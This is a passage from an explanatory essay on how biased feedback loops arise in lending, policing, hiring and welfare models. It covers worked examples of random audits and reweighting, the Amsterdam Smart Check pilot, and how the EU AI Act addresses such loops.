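Finally, the label was the company's own hiring decision, so more interviews would not correct any bias in its interviewers' judgement.

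### The price of a random audit

An organisation can use the UCB algorithm, which makes no random choices, or run a random audit, in which it overrides the model for a few cases picked by chance.

Suppose a lender earns £100 on each repaid loan and loses £400 on each default. It breaks even on applicants with an 80% chance of repaying. It approves 6,000 applicants, 90% of whom repay, and refuses 4,000, of whom it expects 70% to repay. It then lends to 200 of the refused applicants, chosen at random.

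Ordinary loans: 6,000 × (0.9 × £100 − 0.1 × £400) = £300,000 profit
Audit loans: 200 × (0.7 × £100 − 0.3 × £400) = £10,000 loss

The audit costs about 3% of the profit if the lender's expectation was right. If the refused applicants actually repay 85% of the time, the audit loans make a profit and the lender learns that it has been turning away good customers.

The 200 loans measure the overall repayment rate of refused applicants to within about 6 points. For a group that received a quarter of the loans, the margin is about 13 points, so an audit meant to protect a small group must sample it more heavily. The lender could save money by auditing only applicants just below its cutoff. If those applicants have a 78% chance of repaying, each loan loses £10 on average instead of £50. But their loans would reveal little about people further below the cutoff, where an old error may have pushed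 a whole group.

### Who bears the risk?

Ethical objections to random decisions are often stronger than financial ones. *The Delayed Societal Cost of Unfairness* (Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo, 2026) notes that learning by exploration can raise ethical concerns, and gives the example of deciding bail with a coin flip. The case for a random decision depends on who could be hurt and whether anyone would learn from the result.

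If a court released some high-risk bail defendants at random, it would learn how they behaved but would put other people at risk. Detaining low-risk defendants at random would take away their liberty and teach the court nothing, because a detained person cannot miss a hearing. Courts can avoid randomizing by using existing differences in strictness between judges, as Li and colleagues did with recruiters.

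Police can randomise places instead of people, for example by sending one patrol in ten to an area chosen by lot. In the policing simulations by She and colleagues, long-term unfairness fell as police discovered more of the crime outside hotspots. Random patrols can still do harm by leading to stops and arrests in places where nobody asked for them. A survey of victims, like the one in Bogotá, can supply some of the same information without sending an officer, but it would miss drug sales and other crimes with no victim to interview.

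Doctors already assign treatments at random in clinical trials. The usual justification is that they do not know which treatment is better and that patients consent. Both conditions could hold at the hospital that wrongly predicted 25% survival with treatment and withheld it from everyone whose predicted survival was below 30%. If the true rate was 40%, the hospital would have to treat about 100 such patients before the margin of error ruled out a rate below 30%. When equipment is scarce, treating each of these patients could mean denying treatment to someone else. A lottery among patients with predictions close to the cutoff is easier to defend than one that ignores large differences in need or benefit.

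### Weighting the records

If an organisation knows each case's chance of entering the data, it can also correct for uneven collection. It weights each record by 1 divided by that chance, a method called inverse-probability weighting.

Suppose a computer sends each day's patrol to area A with a probability of 90% or area B with a probability of 10%, and the patrol finds every crime in the area it visits that day.

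| Over 100 days | Area A | Area B |
|---|---|---|
| Crimes committed | 200 | 300 |
| Crimes recorded, on average | 180 | 30 |
| Weight of each record | 1 / 0.9 = 1.11 | 1 / 0.1 = 10 |
| Weighted total | 200 | 300 |

The raw records make A look six times as bad as B, when B has more crime. The weights work because a crime with a probability p of being recorded adds 1/p to the total if it is recorded and nothing if it isn't:

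average contribution = p × (1/p) + (1 − p) × 0 = 1

Every crime then counts once on average, wherever the patrols went, so a model trained on the weighted records no longer learns the old pattern of patrols. The urn correction achieves the same result by discarding records. Developers can also use the weights during training, by multiplying the model's error on each example by that example's weight.

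The correction adds noise. The patrol might happen to visit B on 7 days or 13 instead of 10, and the weighted total would then be about 210 or 390. If B had only a 1% chance of a visit each day, each record from B would count as 100, and there would be a 37% chance of no visits to B in 100 days.

The method fails if B has no chance of a visit. The weight would be 1/0, and there would be no records to apply it to. B's recorded total would be zero whether it had 300 crimes or none, so no calculation on the records could distinguish the two cases.

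Li and colleagues used this kind of weighting to estimate how many of each algorithm's choices the company would have hired. If recruiters interviewed 5% of one kind of applicant, each applicant interviewed counted as 20. The researchers checked that everyone the algorithms selected had some chance of being interviewed by the recruiters, but they had to estimate those chances from the applicants' recorded features. Such estimates are wrong when a decision depends on something unrecorded, like the county court judgment that led a loan officer to refuse an applicant with a good score.

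An organisation that wants to weight its records later needs some randomness in its choices and must record each applicant's probability of selection at the time. Exploration alone does not guarantee this randomness. For a given set of data, a UCB algorithm either picks an applicant or does not, so the probability is always 0 or 1.

### When equal lending lowers a group's scores

Another approach constrains the decisions instead of changing the data, for example by requiring a lender to approve applicants from two groups at the same rate. *Delayed Impact of Fair Machine Learning* (Liu, Dean and colleagues, 2018) examines how such rules affect the people they are meant to help.

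In their main simulation, a borrower's credit score rises by 75 points after repayment and falls by 150 after a default. Someone with a probability p of repaying can expect this change:

expected change = 75p − 150(1 − p)

A loan helps the borrower on average only if the probability of repayment is above two thirds. A lender that loses four times as much on a default as it earns on a repaid loan breaks even at 80%. Loans to people whose probability of repayment is between these thresholds therefore cost the lender money but help the borrowers on average. Random audits are easiest to justify in this range, because the lender bears the expected loss.

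As a lender approves more of a group, the group's average score first rises, because the safest borrowers come first, and then falls. Liu and colleagues call this the outcome curve. In an invented group of 100 applicants, 20 have a 90% chance of repaying, 20 have a 70% chance and 60 have a 50% chance. With the lender's earlier profits and losses, the results are:

| Share of the group approved | Change in the group's average score | Lender's profit from the group |
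|---|---|---|
| 20% | +10.5 | £1,000 |
| 40% | +12.0 | £0 |
| 60% | +4.5 | −£3,000 |
| 80% | −3.0 | −£6,000 |

A lender that cares only about profit would stop at 20%. Suppose a second group has 900 applicants, 720 of whom have a 90% chance of repaying and the rest a 50% chance. Lending to those 720 earns £36,000. If the law or the lender's own policy required equal approval rates, the most profitable common rate would be 80%, because the lender would rather lose £6,000 on the small group than give up good loans in the large one. The small group's average score would then fall by 3 points instead of rising by 10.5.

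Liu and colleagues found the same effect with 301,536 real credit scores from 2003. When defaults cost the lender four times what repayments earned, equal approval rates lowered the average score of Black borrowers. Equal opportunity, which equalises approval rates only among people who would repay, raised it by about as much as lending for profit alone did. When defaults cost ten times as much, the lender was more cautious and neither rule lowered the average. Neither rule is always safer. Equal opportunity can also lead to too many loans, and in some cases to fewer than an unconstrained lender would grant.

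Biased records strengthen the case for a constraint. If a lender underestimates a group's ability to repay, it lends to too few of the group's members, and a rule that makes it lend more is less likely to make it lend too much. Liu and colleagues also suggest maximizing the group's average score directly, within a limit on lost profit. In the example, the best approval rate for the small group is 40%. This would cost the lender £1,000 compared with its most profitable policy, while equal approval rates would cost £7,000. But the lender would need a reliable forecast of how loans affect borrowers.

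A fairness constraint can also reduce a lender's later losses when borrowers return. Valdrighi and colleagues simulated 500,000 applicants using the same source of credit data. In their simulation, an applicant just below the break-even point who repaid a loan came back as a safer customer. When the policy aimed to help the worse-off group without reducing approvals in the other, giving fairness some weight lowered later losses compared with ignoring it. But under a policy that narrowed the gap partly by refusing more white applicants, later losses in the main comparison were lowest when fairness had no weight.

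The most worrying result came from an extreme version in which scores could fall after a default but never rise. Approving more Black applicants made them less likely to repay later, yet the lender's decisions became more accurate because more of its later refusals were correct. A lender that judged the policy by accuracy would have considered it an improvement despite the harm to those applicants.

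These two lending studies follow borrowers through only one round of decisions. Incentives may matter more over a longer period. VentureBeat's *Researchers investigate whether fairness constraints mitigate bias in algorithms* describes a 2020 study in which approval had two opposing effects. It can give people a "leg-up" that improves their qualifications, but easier approval can also reduce their motivation to become qualified. Fairness constraints helped only when the first effect was stronger, and sometimes reinforced the existing gap.

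### Equal every year, unequal overall

Repeating a fairness test every round does not solve the problem either. Srinivasan (2020), in *ML-fairness-gym*, describes simulations by Google researchers, published by D'Amour and colleagues as *Fairness Is Not Static*, that extended Liu and colleagues' lending example to many rounds. A lender that met the equal opportunity rule at every step still treated the groups unequally over the whole period. Invented figures show how this can happen:

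| | Good borrowers in A | Approved | Good borrowers in B | Approved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Year 1 | 900 | 720 (80%) | 100 | 80 (80%) |
| Year 2 | 100 | 50 (50%) | 900 | 450 (50%) |
| Both years | 1,000 | 770 (77%) | 1,000 | 530 (53%) |

The gap is zero in each year and 24 points over both, because most of B's good borrowers applied in the year when the lender was strict. This is Simpson's paradox, in which a pattern that holds in every part of the data disappears or reverses in the total. Both calculations are correct. The yearly figures show how the lender treated people who applied at the same time, and the total shows which group got a larger share of the loans it deserved. A lender has to decide which of these to equalise before it chooses a constraint.

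Srinivasan also explains that an ordinary test set contains a fixed group of past applicants, so it cannot show how a new rule would change the scores of the people who apply next. De Pasquale and colleagues similarly argue that if a recommender platform corrects its rankings only once, the feedback continues and can bring the disparity back. They propose making long-term fairness one of the system's goals instead of enforcing fairness at every step.

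### How few remedies have faced a second round

Few studies have tested remedies for this kind of loop over repeated model updates, even in recommender systems, which should offer the best evidence because they retrain often and their owners can run experiments on millions of users. Stoecker and colleagues screened 347 papers and found only 24 that ran such a test, in a simulation or on live users, and two of those were not about recommenders. An earlier survey they cite, on the tendency to favour popular items, found that 115 of 127 studies used fixed data without updating the model.

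Of the 24 studies, 13 measured only performance, such as clicks, and four measured only fairness. Seven measured both, including the study of FairSense, which is not a recommender system. Ten of the 24 included a live test, but only three of those measured fairness. Two of the live tests tried exploration methods, and both reported only performance, so they can show whether exploration was good for the platform but not whether it helped the creators or users whom the old system had neglected.

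Seventeen of the remedies changed how the model learned or made predictions, for example by reweighting its training examples. Only two changed the data beforehand. The studies used different measures, and the field lacks a widely used simulator, so nobody can rank the remedies from these results. Stoecker and colleagues also cite simulations in which remedies worked at first but failed after more rounds. Their search covered two publishers' databases, a preprint site and one earlier review, and may have missed relevant work.

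### Choosing a remedy for each loop

The remedy has to act on the link through which the bias returns.

| How the bias returns | Remedy | What the remedy requires |
|---|---|---|
| Outcomes exist only for the cases a model selects | Exploration or random audits, with weighting | Some chance of selection for every kind of case |
| Badly served users leave | Training that protects the worst-served group | Errors that differ more between groups than within them |
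| Decisions change people or their outcomes | Rules chosen for their effect on people | A tested forecast of how people respond |
| Models train on other models' outputs | New human data in every round | A way to tell human data from synthetic data |
| Models label the data for research | A random sample labelled by people | Human labels without a shared bias |

The evidence for these changes is uneven. Experiments over many rounds support worst-group training and adding fresh human data, though mostly in simulations or with small models. The hiring study ran its algorithms through 16 months of real applications, but used only archived records. The lending studies, which examine rules chosen by their effect on people, cover a single round.

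Fixing one link in the loop can leave another unchanged. If a lender approves some risky applicants at random but charges them its usual high interest rate, it will not learn how many defaults the rate caused. None of these methods can correct a bad label, such as the health software's use of cost as a measure of illness.

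## What have public bodies tried, and what does the law require?

Amsterdam tried one of these remedies, reweighting, in Smart Check, a model that predicted which real welfare applications needed an investigation. The city began work on the model in 2019. Officials hoped to investigate fewer people, find problems in a larger share of the cases they investigated, and avoid bias against vulnerable groups.

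Amsterdam disclosed its code and ran tests on its data for journalists, so an unusual amount is public. Lighthouse Reports, an investigative newsroom, worked with MIT Technology Review and the Dutch newspaper Trouw, and published the analysis. Their account of the project appears in the Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025).

### Labels from past investigations

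Before Smart Check, caseworkers screened every application and sent suspicious ones to investigators, who could demand bank statements, summon applicants and visit their homes. The city trained its model on 3,400 past investigations. The labels were selective because the data left out people who had never been investigated.

More than half of the training cases had the label "investigation-worthy", but caseworkers flagged only about 7% of people on benefits. A model trained on such data will tend to score ordinary applicants too high unless someone adjusts for the difference. The city acknowledged that the label was open to interpretation.

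Until 2007, the city's policy was to visit every applicant at home. The visits could have given the city an outcome for every applicant, but they meant intruding on all of them.

Smart Check used 15 features, including an applicant's assets, previous benefits and number of recorded addresses. The city left out nationality, gender and age, and tried to avoid features that could stand in for them, such as postcodes. The model sent applications with a score above 0.56 for further investigation.

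### The first model

The city tested the first model on applications from April 2021 to March 2022. Investigators rechecked the applications it flagged, with no consequences for the applicants. The model was 14% more likely to wrongly flag men than women, and almost twice as likely to wrongly flag people with a non-Western nationality as people with a Western one, even though nationality was not one of its features.

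Lighthouse's figures for Dutch and non-Dutch applicants show how much the result depends on the measure.

| Measure, first model | Dutch | Non-Dutch |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the group flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Share of the group wrongly flagged | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Share wrongly flagged, among people with nothing to investigate | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| Share of flags that were wrong | 39.6% | 33.3% |

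The city chose the second measure to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly. This measure is also practical because it requires outcomes only for the people the model flagged. But it cannot show whether the model overlooks more errors in one group than in another.

By the last measure, the model treated Dutch applicants worse. The measures disagree partly because the label "investigation-worthy" was more common among non-Dutch applicants. The figures imply that about 60% of them had it, compared with 47% of Dutch applicants. The records cannot show how much of this difference came from applicants' mistakes and how much from how staff chose and judged cases.

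The city also tested its caseworkers for bias, which organisations rarely do before they introduce a model. The caseworkers had the opposite bias and were more likely to wrongly flag women and Dutch nationals. This could be the bias reversal that Rambachan and Roth described, if caseworkers referred Dutch applicants on weaker grounds and investigators therefore found fewer problems among them. The published analysis does not test this explanation.

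### Reweighting the records

The city then changed how much each training record counted. Suppose the data contain 100 applicants with a Western nationality, 40 of them investigation-worthy, and 100 with a non-Western nationality, 60 of them investigation-worthy. The following invented weights make the label equally common in both groups:

| Records | Number | Weight | Weighted total |
|---|---|---|---|
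| Western, investigation-worthy | 40 | 50 / 40 = 1.25 | 50 |
| Western, not investigation-worthy | 60 | 50 / 60 = 0.83 | 50 |
| Non-Western, investigation-worthy | 60 | 50 / 60 = 0.83 | 50 |
| Non-Western, not investigation-worthy | 40 | 50 / 40 = 1.25 | 50 |

In the weighted data, nationality no longer predicts the label, so the model gains less from features that stand in for nationality. But weighting doesn't change the labels, so if an investigator wrongly called an application suspicious, the model still learns from that mistake.

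In the city's tests, reweighting almost removed the gap between Western and non-Western applicants. The model also appeared 20% more accurate than caseworkers. But Lighthouse found that the gap between parents and other applicants widened, and so did the gap between Dutch and non-Dutch applicants in the share of flags that were wrong. Hans de Zwart, an informal adviser to the city, warned that equal results for migrants as a whole could still hide unfair treatment of migrant women.

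### The live pilot

In 2023, the city ran nearly 1,600 new applications through the reweighted Smart Check model. Lighthouse dates the pilot from June to August, while the city's *Researchworthiness* entry in the Algorithm Register, a public list of government algorithms, gives April to July. Smart Check flagged more people than caseworkers had and was hardly better at finding cases that needed investigation. Its bias had also changed direction. It was now 22% more likely to wrongly flag women than men, and more likely to wrongly flag Dutch nationals than other applicants.

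Nobody has fully explained the change. Lighthouse suggests the cutoff was too low, which fits the high share of suspicious cases in the training data. A low cutoff explains why the model flagged too many people, but not why the pattern reversed.

Chance may partly explain the result. Suppose half of the 1,600 applicants were women, and the model wrongly flagged 10% of the men and 12.2% of the women. The model would then be 22% more likely to wrongly flag women, but the gap of 2.2 percentage points would have a margin of error of about 3 points. The result also depended on the people who checked the flags. If they confirmed flags on migrants more readily, fewer of those flags would count as mistakes.

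In November 2023, Rutger Groot Wassink, the city official in charge of social affairs, stopped the pilot. He later said he would have found it hard to justify an algorithm with "enormous bias". Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, had wanted about 12 more months of testing. The city estimated the project cost about €500,000, plus €35,000 for a consultancy.

According to the research platform openresearch.amsterdam, however, the pilot did well on its chosen measures and ended because of the city council's concerns. Groot Wassink's explanation and the outcome data fit Lighthouse's account better. Lighthouse's evidence has limits too, because the city ran the tests itself and could not exactly reproduce some of its earlier results.

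Smart Check never completed a feedback loop, because the city stopped the project before retraining the model on cases it had selected. If the project had continued, people the model did not flag would seldom have entered the next training set. Staff could still have referred them for investigation, but only if they seemed suspicious to someone, so these referrals would have been less informative than a random sample. Algorithm Audit, a Dutch organisation that gives non-binding ethical advice, recommends combining several selection methods, including random sampling, to break feedback loops in checks on people who already receive welfare (*Risicoprofilering heronderzoek bijstandsuitkering*).

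After the pilot, the city went back to screening by caseworkers, although its own tests had found them biased against women and Dutch nationals. It promised a report on human bias in the welfare process but postponed it several times.

### The childcare benefits scandal

Amsterdam's officials designed Smart Check with an earlier failure in mind. In 2019, the public learned that the Dutch national government had used an algorithm to create risk profiles for childcare benefits fraud. According to the Pulitzer Center, the authorities wrongly accused nearly 35,000 parents over six years, most of them migrants or the children of migrants. Families went into debt, some fell into poverty, and the government resigned in 2021.

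The number of victims in such cases cannot establish that there was a feedback loop, although people often describe the cases that way. A loop of the kind found in the policing simulations remains an inference unless there is evidence both that the model learned from earlier fraud decisions and that decisions it had prompted later returned as training data.

If there was a feedback loop, it would have put false accusations into both the training data and the records used to check the model, making the errors harder to find. If the model stayed fixed or learned only from older cases, it could still have harmed thousands of families by repeating the same error, but retraining would not have made the harm grow.

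The distinction also affects the remedy. Correcting the families' records would help the families in either case, but it would improve future models only if those models were trained on the records.

### What the AI Act requires

The European Union's AI Act is one of the few laws that mention feedback loops directly. Its main duties on data and bias apply to "high-risk" systems, which include AI used for certain sensitive purposes, such as hiring, credit scoring and welfare decisions, and AI used as a safety component in products such as medical devices. Most of the duties fall on the provider, the organisation that develops a system and puts it on the market or into service. The Act calls an organisation that uses the system a deployer. A city that builds its own model, as Amsterdam did, can be both provider and deployer.

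The fourth paragraph of the European Commission's *Article 15* sets the rule for feedback loops in high-risk systems that "continue to learn" after release. Providers must design these systems to minimize the chance that "possibly biased outputs" affect what the system later takes in, and must take appropriate measures against any loops that remain.

A credit model that updates nightly on new repayments would be an example. Its provider might use a random sample of loans to measure the loop, or weight the records to correct for uneven selection. The article does not specify a method, a numerical limit on bias, or how many rounds a provider should test.

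The rule is part of an article on accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, so *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) treats feedback loops as one cause of distribution shift, in which the data a model receives in use begin to differ from its training data. A provider that tested only for falling accuracy would miss loops that bring the data closer to the model's predictions, as in the theory of the housing market.

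Article 10 of the European Union's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024) requires providers of high-risk systems to examine their training, validation and test data for biases that could harm people's health, safety or fundamental rights, or lead to illegal discrimination. This applies "especially where data outputs influence inputs for future operations". Providers must then take measures to detect, prevent and mitigate such biases. They must also state their assumptions about what the data measure. That requirement might have led the makers of the American health software to question their use of cost as a measure of need.

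### Sensitive data for bias tests

Comparing groups often requires information such as ethnicity, which European privacy law protects. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI*, a set of amendments adopted in July 2026, moved the rules on using such data for bias tests from Article 10 to a new Article 4a. Providers of high-risk systems may use the data only if other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not be good enough. They must restrict access to the data and delete it once they have corrected the bias or the retention period has ended, whichever comes first.

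Article 4a extends this permission to deployers and to providers of other AI systems, and mentions outputs that influence later inputs. A bank that buys a credit model could therefore test it for bias among its own customers. But the extension does not require anyone to test for bias.

The deletion rule could make feedback loops harder to track. If a provider corrects a bias and deletes the sensitive data, it may have to collect such data again to check whether the bias has returned after the next update.

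### When the duties begin

As of December 2026, neither Article 10 nor Article 15 applies yet. Both were due to take effect on 2 August 2026, but the amendments postponed them because technical standards, guidance and national authorities were not ready. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* confirms the new dates.

| High-risk system | When Articles 10 and 15 apply |
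|---|---|
| New systems for sensitive uses, such as hiring, credit or welfare | 2 December 2027 |
| New systems in regulated products, such as medical devices | 2 August 2028 |
| Older systems intended for public authorities | By 2 August 2030, or earlier if the design changes significantly |
| Other older systems | Only if the design changes significantly |

The last row leaves a large gap. A company could release a hiring model in 2027, before the duties begin, and keep using it for years without having to meet them. Further copies of the same type and model are also exempt as long as the design stays unchanged. It is unclear from the amendments whether retraining on new data counts as a significant change in design. If it does not, a company could keep retraining an exempt model on the model's own decisions.

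### What the rules leave out

The explicit rule on feedback loops covers systems that continue to learn after release. Many organisations instead keep a model fixed for a year, collect new records and then train a replacement by hand. The records carry the same bias in both cases, but it is less clear that a model replaced this way "continues to learn". Article 10 partly covers this case, because the provider of a new high-risk version has to examine its training data, including any effect of earlier outputs. Article 10 does not apply if the old version's exemption also covers the new one.

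A loop can also operate without retraining. For example, an applicant who is refused credit may apply elsewhere, and those further applications can lower their credit score. Earlier outputs then influence later inputs, but the model has not learned from them, so the rule on continued learning does not clearly apply. Examining the training data before release would not reveal the effect, because it appears only once people use the system.

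Monitoring a system after release might detect compounding bias. According to the AI Act Explorer, an online edition of the law, such monitoring should help providers deal with risks from systems that keep learning. The European Commission must publish guidance on monitoring plans, with a voluntary template, by September 2027. For feedback loops, a useful plan would track complaints and errors, record which decisions the model had influenced, and compare several rounds of the loop.

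Responsibility is harder to assign when a feedback loop runs through the public web. For example, one company's model may write biased text, which a user publishes and another company collects as training data. Articles 10 and 15 apply to high-risk systems, while general-purpose models, which can write text for many uses, have separate rules that took effect in August 2025. The developer of a general-purpose model therefore has no duty under Articles 10 and 15 to check whether its training text came from earlier models, unless it also provides a high-risk system.

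Article 50(2) of the Act could also help indirectly. It requires providers of systems that generate text, images, audio or video to mark the output as artificial. It began to apply in August 2026, and providers of systems already on the market had until 2 December 2026 to comply. Reliable marks would help developers separate human data from synthetic data, which they must do to keep adding fresh human data in every round. But the article does not require companies that later collect the text to look for the marks.
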